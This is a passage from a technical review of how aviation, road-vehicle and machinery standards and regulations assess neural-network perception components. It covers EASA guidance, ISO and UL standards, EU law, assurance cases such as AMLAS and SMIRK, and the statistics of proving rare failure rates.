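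This works well for the taxiing aircraft's steering law, φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂. The perception network's code is also short, mostly loops that multiply and add numbers. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands of weights set during training, and no weight corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore tyre marks". Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because processing a single image runs nearly every line.

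SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the new aviation standard, identifies the same gap: a machine produces the detailed design, and engineers can't trace it directly to what the aircraft needs. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency says that breaking requirements down into finer ones may not fully describe a learned model's behaviour, because that behaviour depends on the data and the learning process (EASA, 2026).

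Nobody can write down every way a runway centreline can look, so the training images in effect become part of the specification. If the images include no wet runways, the specification has a gap that no code review will reveal. The new aviation documents therefore focus on data, operating conditions and measured performance.

### EASA's concept paper

EASA published issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people (level 1) or work in a team with them (level 2), and one of its examples is an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. It isn't binding, and EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first set rather than definitive guidance. However, EASA can refer to them in an individual certification project, so manufacturers have a reason to follow them now.

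These objectives are the most relevant to disturbed sensor data:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | Give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development, and check it on test data |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Verify that the output is stable under expected fluctuations such as sensor noise |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Verify that the network is robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and test it on images outside its operating conditions |
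| IMP-06 | Verify that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07 | Design the system to report its confidence and to check that inputs and outputs stay within specified limits |

The stability and robustness objectives each appear twice because the applicant must verify both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft, which may round numbers differently. LM-13 also calls for adversarial test cases to find inputs that disrupt the network's behavior but aren't covered by any requirement.

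The disturbances in the stability tests should be similar in size to those expected in the operational design domain. A certificate for pixel changes of up to 1/255 is therefore useful for these objectives only if the engineer can show that normal sensor noise stays below that level. The engineer can't choose the bound on pixel changes, ε, just because it is the largest value a verifier can handle.

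### The limit on performance in operation

For LM-04, EASA suggests statistical learning theory. A classical result limits the gap G between the error rate on the training data and the error rate in operation:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{D\,\ln(2N/D) + \ln(1/c)}{N}}$$

Here N is the number of training samples, c is the chance that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension, which measures how wide a variety of patterns this type of network can fit. For a network that estimates distance, an error could be any estimate off by more than 1 m. With D = 100,000, a million images and c = 0.05, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 12 billion images.

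EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks, and suggests using bounds based on a separate test set, which don't depend on the network's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 15,000 independent test images are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. As with conformal calibration, the images would have to come from many separate landings, and the result would not hold against an attacker.

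### Operating conditions and coverage

EASA distinguishes the conditions in which the whole system should work from those in which the learned component should work. The system's conditions might be daytime landings with at least 5 km of visibility. The component's conditions have to describe what affects the network's performance, such as the camera angle, the image contrast and how many pixels the runway fills. If the two descriptions don't match, the network may be operating outside its specified conditions even though the aircraft is within its own.

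In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) criticises the guidance for giving little help with this translation.

The applicant also has to test performance for every pair of operating parameters. Suppose there are ten parameters, such as fog density and sun angle, each with five settings. That makes 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations of settings each, so the tests must include 1,125 pairwise combinations. All ten parameters together have nearly ten million combinations. Testing only pairs is practical, but the tests could miss a combination of three conditions, such as fog, a low sun and a wet runway, even if they include every two of them together.

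EASA's monitoring objectives call for the system to check the range and distribution of its inputs, and for the results to be recorded. This monitoring corresponds roughly to Dario and colleagues' three landing monitors, but EASA sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for these checks.

EASA leaves verification of the fully integrated system to conventional methods. It asks for tests with the real sensors and neighbouring systems connected, but its learning-assurance objectives don't require an invariant set or a bound on the vehicle's path. The European space industry's machine-learning handbook (ECSS, 2024) treats the robustness of a control loop driven by a neural network as a separate topic, but it is non-binding guidance for spacecraft engineers.

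### From guidance to aviation rules

EASA published its first proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It would turn the earlier guidance into general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering subjects such as robustness, explainability and human oversight. As Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains, the requirements would depend on how much authority the AI has and how its failure would affect safety.

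The proposal has no legal force yet. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still to respond to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which had not appeared by then, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It has a lot to cover, because the EASA terms of reference for this work include rules on air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes among those that may be affected.

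In June 2026, EASA released a proposed issue 03 of its concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 is limited to systems that assist people or work with them. Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present, so it could eventually cover an aircraft that taxis entirely by itself.

### ED-324/ARP6983

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The standard will be voluntary unless authorities accept it as a way to meet their rules.

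The first edition will cover only networks that have learned from labelled examples and stay unchanged in service. It is also limited to development assurance level C, which is for components whose failure would have major but not catastrophic effects, such as a much higher crew workload. Level A is for components whose failure could destroy the aircraft. For large aircraft, authorities usually expect major failures to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones less than once in a billion.

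This limit needn't exclude learned components from every critical function. Conventional aviation guidelines allow some functions whose failure could be catastrophic to combine a level A component with an independent level C component. In principle, a level C network could therefore steer an aircraft while a separate level A system keeps it on the runway. The level A system would need its own source of position data. Rober and colleagues' safety filter would be hard to use as the level A system because it relies on the same network's estimates.

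The August 2025 draft treats sensors as hardware that can fail at random. This works for a broken camera, whose failure rate engineers can estimate, but in fog a working camera produces a poor image, so the operating conditions and performance requirements have to account for fog. SAE International and EUROCAE also leave information security out of the first edition. EUROCAE's committee is drafting a separate report on it, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until guidance is available, a manufacturer can follow the August 2025 draft and still have no agreed method for dealing with a spoofed signal.

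In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also calls for more research on monitoring during operation. It is a research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, so it doesn't impose requirements on manufacturers or commit the FAA to a particular kind of evidence.

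### Road vehicles: faults, performance limits and attacks

The main road-vehicle standards separate disturbances by cause. A system may miss the same obstacle because its camera has failed, because fog blocks the view or because an attacker has deceived the camera, but a different standard applies to each case.

| Cause | Main document | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Failed camera | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and make the vehicle safe before the fault causes harm |
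| Fog | ISO 21448 | Find out which conditions cause dangerous behaviour and reduce the risk |
| Spoofed signal | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Analyse possible attacks, protect the vehicle and respond to new threats |

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The current edition, the second, dates from 2018, and a third is in preparation. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers and suppliers widely use it. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. For the highest rating, ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

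The standard also covers the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. In the earlier example with 4.8 m to spare, the braking car would have 0.24 s to detect a failed camera and switch to a fallback that brakes.

Engineers can divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. For instance, a learned camera system would not need a safety rating if an independent radar system met the whole ASIL D requirement. Two cameras with separate electronics would not be independent in fog, because fog would degrade both.

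### Performance limits without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. The cause may be a poor specification or limited performance, such as a network that can't recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on an assistance system. The collisions in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla fall under the standard if the cameras were working as designed but didn't capture clear enough images.

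Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a limitation into a hazard. They try to make known hazardous situations safe and use analysis, simulation and driving to find unknown ones. The standard requires them to set acceptance criteria but does not specify the numbers. A strict criterion is hard to confirm by driving alone. If the target is fewer than one dangerous event per million hours, a car would have to drive for about three million hours, or 216 million km at 20 m/s, without such an event to give 95% confidence that it meets the target.

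ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes a cybersecurity management system compulsory in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. The regulation lists false satellite-navigation messages as a threat. A printed pattern on a road sign is less obviously a cybersecurity threat, because the attacker never touches the vehicle's electronics.

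Separating the causes lets specialists deal with each, but there may then be no analysis that adds up their effects. The causes can occur together, for example if an attacker chooses a foggy day. If the fault, fog and attack analyses each allow the distance estimate to be 2 m too long, the combined error could reach 6 m, which exceeds the braking car's 4.8 m margin.

### Learned components and automated driving

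ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish before experts agree on a full standard. Engineers have to translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, including its robustness, then choose suitable data, test the component and monitor its performance after release. This helps with errors that don't fit the older standards well, such as a network misreading wet roads because of mistakes in its training labels, even though the camera, computer and code all work correctly.

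UL 4600, a US standard now in its third edition (2023), covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It is voluntary and free to read online. It requires the manufacturer to produce an assurance case that addresses long lists of possible problems, including degraded sensors and the limits of machine learning. The case must also include measurable indicators that show during operation whether its argument still holds. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a sensor layout or pass mark.

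UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and is binding in countries that apply it. It requires a system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range, which would include fog, and to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

The UN is preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that, unlike Regulation 157, would not be limited to one driving function. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026, and the responsible world forum scheduled a vote for June. The regulation is expected to enter into force in early 2027. Manufacturers would have to present an assurance case, pass an audit of their safety management and tests of the vehicle, and report on safety after sale.

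### Machinery and general standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards derive from it, including ISO 26262. The current edition dates from 2010, and a third is in preparation. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. It advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. People sometimes cite this as forbidding AI in critical systems, but the advice does not cover other uses of AI, and the standard contains little about neural networks that process images.

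ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of this gap. It groups AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify extra properties and methods that would reduce the risk enough.
- Class III: no such set of properties and methods is known.

A taxiing network would fit best in class II, if engineers can define its operating conditions and bound its errors. The report also describes architectures in which a conventional component supervises the AI, limits its commands or takes over from it. As a technical report, it contains no requirements to comply with. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements in part 1, guidance in part 2 and worked examples in part 3. All three parts were still in preparation in 2025.

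ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft international standard. The ISO/IEC preview of that draft defines stability as the ability to give an unchanged output under specified disturbances. This definition suits a classifier better than a distance estimate. For a distance estimate, an engineer needs the related concept of sensitivity, which is how much the output changes.

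### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's new Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand both ordinary external influences and reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks, which the road-vehicle standards treat separately. For some systems, the machine must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year.

An independent body must assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this wording covers a network that does not change after sale. If it doesn't, a frozen network that triggers a robot's brakes could be exempt from this assessment, even though corrupted sensor data can affect it just as badly.

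Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. They also warn that a narrower legal definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking from the high-risk rules.

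### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which developers can achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, developers must also prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

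These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 15 affects most aircraft and cars only indirectly. The EU must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, as NPA 2025-07 does for aviation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a similar arrangement. Ståhl and Romani explain that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add the AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until then. They object that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

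According to the *Robustness guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, the main standard for this part of the Act will be EN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness. The standard was still a draft in December 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard's definition of robustness could therefore have more practical effect than the broad wording of Article 15.

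### Whether a robustness certificate counts as evidence

None of these documents accepts a robustness certificate alone as proof that a system is safe. Several accept formal methods as part of the evidence, and EASA is the most specific about where they can be used.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions but says current research appears limited to local evaluations. A CROWN certificate is local because it covers the neighbourhood of one image. EASA also suggests using formal tools to find inputs that make the network fail, then adding those inputs to the training data. A tool can help find these inputs even if it can't complete a proof.

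EASA is more definite about converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer. It expects this step to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. For example, engineers could prove that the converted network's estimates never differ from the original's by more than 5 cm on a stated set of images. They would then add 5 cm to the original network's error bound on those images.

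ISO/IEC 24029-2 provides a method for formally assessing robustness, but it doesn't set how robust a system must be for a vehicle to be safe. The published description of the draft ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 lists mathematical proof among the ways to show that AI systems are robust, especially in safety-critical uses. Aviation has accepted proofs for conventional software since 2011, when DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allowed them to replace some tests. A robustness certificate could be used in the same way, but engineers would first need a requirement that specifies the images, the disturbances and the largest acceptable δ.

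Engineers would also have to justify their trust in the verifier. Under DO-178C, a tool that replaces a verification step needs qualification unless someone checks its output. The 2026 verification competition penalised even leading tools for wrong answers, so an authority would have good reason to ask for qualification. A separate program that checks each proof could reduce the work, because engineers would have to qualify the small checker instead of the much larger verifier.

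### Common demands and differences

| Subject | Common demand | Aviation | Road vehicles | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | State where the system is meant to work | EASA wants separate conditions for the learned component | Engineers also look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour | The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and limits |
| Disturbed inputs | Show safe behaviour under expected disturbances | EASA includes noise, weather and adversarial inputs, but the first ED-324 leaves out security | Separate documents cover faults, performance limits and attacks | One regulation covers external influences and foreseeable attacks |
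| Architecture | Provide a safe response when a component fails | The first ED-324 limits learned components to level C | ISO 26262 lets independent elements share a requirement | TR 5469 describes conventional components that supervise AI |
| Monitoring | Detect problems during operation | EASA wants checks on inputs, outputs and confidence | ISO 26262 limits the time to respond to faults, and UL 4600 requires safety indicators | The Machinery Regulation requires some systems to record safety decisions |
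| Formal certificates | No document accepts one as sufficient | "Promising" for robustness, and probably necessary for checking a converted network | No specific role for certificates of image robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers a method but no pass mark |
| Legal position in December 2026 | General safety law already applies | EASA's AI rules are still proposals | UN Regulation 157 binds automated lane-keeping systems, while the ISO standards are voluntary | The new regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with further AI rules due by August 2028 |

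## Building the safety argument from the technical guarantees

The standards call for evidence on operating conditions, disturbances, faults and learned components, but the manufacturer has to work out how this evidence together shows that the vehicle is safe. The usual way to do this is with an assurance case, which starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, divides it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. UL 4600 requires an assurance case for autonomous vehicles. Practice in aviation is less settled. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that EASA's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention assurance cases, although Werner describes the learned component's operating conditions as a key part of the developer's argument.

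### An assurance case for the braking car

The top claim is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle while it is in its stated domain. Suppose the domain is straight roads in daylight, at up to 20 m/s, with obstacles that come into view at least 45 m ahead. As in the earlier stopping-distance budget, braking at 70% of full deceleration takes 36 m and a delay of 0.1 s adds 2 m. If a disturbance is too large for the robustness certificate, the car may not react for three frames before the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback brakes, which adds another 3 m. The distance estimate can also have a clean-input error of 1.5 m and a disturbance-induced error of 0.5 m. The total is 43 m, so a car that brakes fully when its distance estimate falls to 44 m has 1 m to spare.

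Each of these figures needs a claim to support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Who checks it in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within the stated set | Weather records, sensor measurements, attack analysis | The list of causes is complete | The image monitor on every frame, and the maker's safety team from recorded exceptions |
| They move the estimate by at most 0.5 m | Robustness certificates | The certificates cover every image the car may receive | The software team, which confirms that each car runs the verified network |
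| The clean-input error is at most 1.5 m | Conformal calibration on test drives | New drives resemble the calibration drives | The data team, with regular drives in a car that measures true distances |
| Braking at 44 m is early enough | Proof about the controller and the plant | The model of the car is accurate | Vehicle engineers, who compare recorded stops with predicted ones |
| The brakes deliver 70% of full deceleration within 0.1 s | Brake tests and wear data | The road has enough grip | The brake control unit, and the workshop at each service |
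| The monitor raises an alarm within three frames | Tests with injected disturbances | Real disturbances resemble the injected ones | The safety team, which looks for missed alarms by comparing camera and radar logs |
| The fallback brakes without using the camera | Track tests and fault analysis | Whatever defeated the camera leaves the fallback working | A self-test at each start, and the safety team after each activation |

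The top claim can be no more certain than the statistical bound in the third row. The second row is hard to support because engineers must either compute a certificate on board for every frame or use a surrogate to prove the bound over a range of physical conditions.

### AMLAS and SACE

The University of York publishes two methods for building such arguments. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with the learned component in six stages:

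1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component.
2. Turn these into requirements that engineers can measure. For example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a limit on how far the box drawn around a pedestrian may exceed the smallest possible one.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the network and test it internally.
5. Verify it with tests, formal proofs or both, using data the developers have never seen.
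6. Install it in the system, test the combination and monitor the assumptions in operation.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for the project's own requirements, evidence and justifications. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) report in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* that projects in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace have used AMLAS. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled data before deployment. If the braking controller had learned by trial and error, engineers could use an adapted version from *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

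*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole vehicle. Its top-level argument pattern has two branches, one for safety within the defined operating context and one for safety outside it. Nothing in the table above addresses the second branch.

Their guidance gives the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow, and can't tell when sleet has become snow. Engineers have to show that the system recognises in time when it is reaching the boundary of the conditions it can work in, doesn't repeatedly cross back and forth, and has a strategy for minimising risk once it is outside them. Often the system can't measure the boundary directly and needs a substitute, such as using the speed of the automatic wipers to estimate the intensity of rain.

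The braking car has this problem too, since it can't measure how far away it could see an obstacle when none is present. It might use the contrast of lane markings at known distances as a substitute. If fog cut the visible distance to 30 m, the car would have to slow to about 16 m/s.

### A published case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part of an emergency-braking system, published with its code and data. Such openness is unusual, and the industrial partners were highly reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability.

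SMIRK exists only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then compares the detected object with the training images and can block the braking, because braking hard for a traffic cone is also dangerous. The domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

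A separate team tested the network on images that the developers had not used.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly located, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

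The system could not meet the limit on false detections without the monitor, but the monitor made it miss pedestrians about 18 times as often. About 92% of the additional misses involved one figure, a construction worker, and the training images contained nobody in work clothes. Once the monitor rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can disable braking for that person.

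In the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% therefore passes the test but does not meet the requirement.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, which is weaker than requiring it to avoid the collision. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, but in two the car still hit the pedestrian, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. Both runs meet SMIRK's requirement but would refute the braking car's top claim, unless that claim's domain excluded pedestrians who appear that close.

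The 208,884 test images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 1,888 simulated encounters with three human figures and two simple shapes. Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle. Their safety case is most useful as a worked example of the method.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

SMIRK's limits are percentages of images, while official safety targets are rates per hour. At 20 frames per second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so an error bound that holds for 99% of frames fails 720 times an hour. Most failures are harmless because there is no obstacle nearby or the next frame corrects the error. But the assurance case has to show this, and the 99% figure doesn't indicate whether the failures are isolated or occur in long runs.

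Calibrating on whole runs avoids that problem but needs far more data. A finite conformal bound with miss rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 runs. For a miss rate of one in ten million, that is 9,999,999 runs. With that many runs, the bound is the largest error in any of them. At about 12 seconds each, the runs would take 33,000 hours of driving towards obstacles.

Testing the finished car has a similar limit. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

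$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The same rule applies to hours of driving.

| Target | Maximum rate per hour | What the figure covers | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, third of four safety levels | 1 in 10 million | Random hardware faults only | 30 million |
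| ISO 26262, ASIL D | 1 in 100 million | Random hardware faults only | 300 million |
| Large aircraft, major failure | 1 in 100,000 | Failures of a function, with no probability assigned to software errors | 300,000 |
| Large aircraft, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | As above | 3 billion |

A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would need more than eight years to accumulate 300 million hours.

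The ASIL D target in the table covers only hardware faults, so a car can meet it and still misjudge distances in fog. ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the target for errors of that kind.

A manufacturer can reduce the testing required by counting dangerous encounters instead of hours driven. Suppose it chooses a target of at most one collision in ten million hours, and the car needs emergency braking once in 100 hours. The system may then fail in at most one of every 100,000 such encounters, and 300,000 encounters without a failure would be enough to show this. Staged encounters count only if they resemble those on the road, and an attacker could make dangerous encounters much more frequent than this calculation assumes.

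### Why the probabilities don't simply multiply

Redundancy seems to simplify the safety argument. Suppose perception fails in one encounter in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 100 of those failures, and the fallback fails one time in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in ten million encounters.

This is correct only if the fallback is as reliable when the other two fail as it is in general. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 takes place in fog so dense that each of the three fails 80% of the time, and that their failures within the fog are independent. All three then fail in 51% of those encounters, a common-cause failure that produces one collision in about 200,000 encounters overall. The true risk is about 50 times the calculated risk, but the fog is so rare that it hardly changes the failure rate of any component tested separately.

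The correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(A)\; P(B \mid A)\; P(C \mid A, B)$$

where A, B and C are failures of perception, monitor and fallback. The last factor is the hard one to measure. Perception and monitor fail together in one encounter in 100,000, and it would take about 300 such cases without a fallback failure to show that the fallback fails less than 1% of the time. Collecting them on the road would take 30 million encounters. Engineers can create the cases by injecting faults, but then they learn only about the faults they thought of.

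Experience with ordinary software gives little reason to assume that separately developed programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on the same images probably share weaknesses too.

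Engineers can still make a reasonable case for independence:

- They can list every known cause of failure and show which component still works under each. If fog blinds the camera and the image monitor, a radar fallback has to work in fog. With at least one working component for every cause, the argument no longer needs independence at all.
- They can separate the components physically, with different sensing principles, power supplies, processors and clocks, and train any learned components on different data.
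- They can test all the components together under the same disturbance, for example in a fog chamber.
- They can exclude a condition that defeats everything from the domain, provided the car can recognise it in time.
- They can assume that some share β of failures is common to two redundant components. If each fails one time in 10,000 and β is 2%, both fail about twice in a million, compared with once in 100 million if they were independent. Hardware engineers take β from experience, but it is hard to see where a trustworthy value for neural networks would come from.

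In their SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to look for common causes of failure at every level of the design. They also suggest considering, for each component, what would happen if its output were "erroneous but credible". For example, a sharp but frozen camera image could cause errors in both the perception system and the monitor.

When the safety argument needs every claim to hold, the failure probabilities in the table can be added instead. The sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one claim fails, however closely the failures are related. For example, if seven claims each fail in at most one encounter in a million, at least one of them fails in at most seven encounters in a million.

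### The dispute over formal certificates

Some safety engineers doubt that robustness certificates add much, because nobody knows the full set of disturbances a car will meet. In their AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues argue that a user can learn little about how a network will perform in rain from a proof covering pixel changes below 0.06 on one image. They want the limit translated into something meaningful in context, such as a steering angle. But they accept formal verification as evidence, and cite a successful proof about a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. That network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so it is clear which situations the proof covers.

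By contrast, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't confirm the low failure rates required. They calculated that the tests would take impossibly long, and added that redundant programs don't solve the problem, because experiments can't confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates either. For neural networks, Borg and colleagues cite a survey by Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels that treats verification primarily as a task for formal solvers.

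Borg and colleagues relied on testing because it is much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. Each of SMIRK's camera images contains about 1.1 million numbers, close to the size at which the 2026 verification competition included no proofs. The SACE guidance also recommends using formal methods cautiously and alongside testing, since a proof applies to a model and every model leaves something out. But it also says that testing can't be exhaustive and that a complex environment is very hard to cover adequately.

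A simple inequality helps to settle what a certificate is worth:

$$P(\text{collision}) \;\le\; q + r$$

Here q is the probability that a disturbance in an encounter goes beyond the certified set without the monitor detecting it, and r is the probability that some other claim fails. If q is one in 1,000, no proof about the network can bring this bound below one in 1,000. The sceptics are right about a certificate that covers only pixel changes of 1/255, because q could be far higher on a road with frequent fog.

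Certificates are more useful when the certified set is defined in physical units, such as fog density or camera angle. Engineers can then measure on every journey how often conditions leave the set, without waiting for a near-collision, and they don't have to test the network's response to each condition inside it. Tests also can't easily replace a worst-case bound when the changes to the sensor data are small and malicious. Showing by measurement alone that q is below one in ten million would still take 30 million encounters. A certificate narrows the problem, but the monitor and the fallback still have to handle whatever it doesn't cover.

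### After retraining or a change of camera

If the manufacturer retrains the network because its distance estimates for white lorries were wrong, the certificates and the calibration bound no longer apply, since they covered only the old weights. The record of collision-free driving no longer applies either, unless the manufacturer can show that the old hours are still relevant. A company that updates its network every month would never accumulate 300 million hours with one version.

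The proof about the controller remains valid as long as the new network's errors stay within the same 2 m, and the brake tests are unaffected. Engineers can run the new network on the stored calibration images instead of repeating the drives, provided the retraining did not use those images and they cover the places where the car will now go. Engineers have to reset any monitor thresholds that depend on the training images or the network.

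Changing the camera requires more rework. The stored images no longer match those the car records, so the calibration drives have to start again. A different lens may collect dirt or scatter sunlight differently, which changes the set of disturbances, and a surrogate trained on the old camera does not imitate the new one.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that under EASA's approach, even a new processor requires an analysis of which objectives need reassessment, and the earlier certification doesn't carry over automatically. AMLAS likewise requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update.

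Software can help track what has lapsed. The method in *ACCESS* (2024) links each claim to the engineering files that support it, so that a program can re-evaluate the case when a file changes. The method can also use data from operation. Its example is an autonomous underwater vehicle. The safety indicators in UL 4600, each attached to part of the argument, serve a similar purpose. For the braking car, one indicator could be how often the camera and radar distances differ by more than 2 m. If that figure rose after a change of camera, the engineers would have reason to doubt the 1.5 m bound on the clean-input error, even if there had been no collisions.
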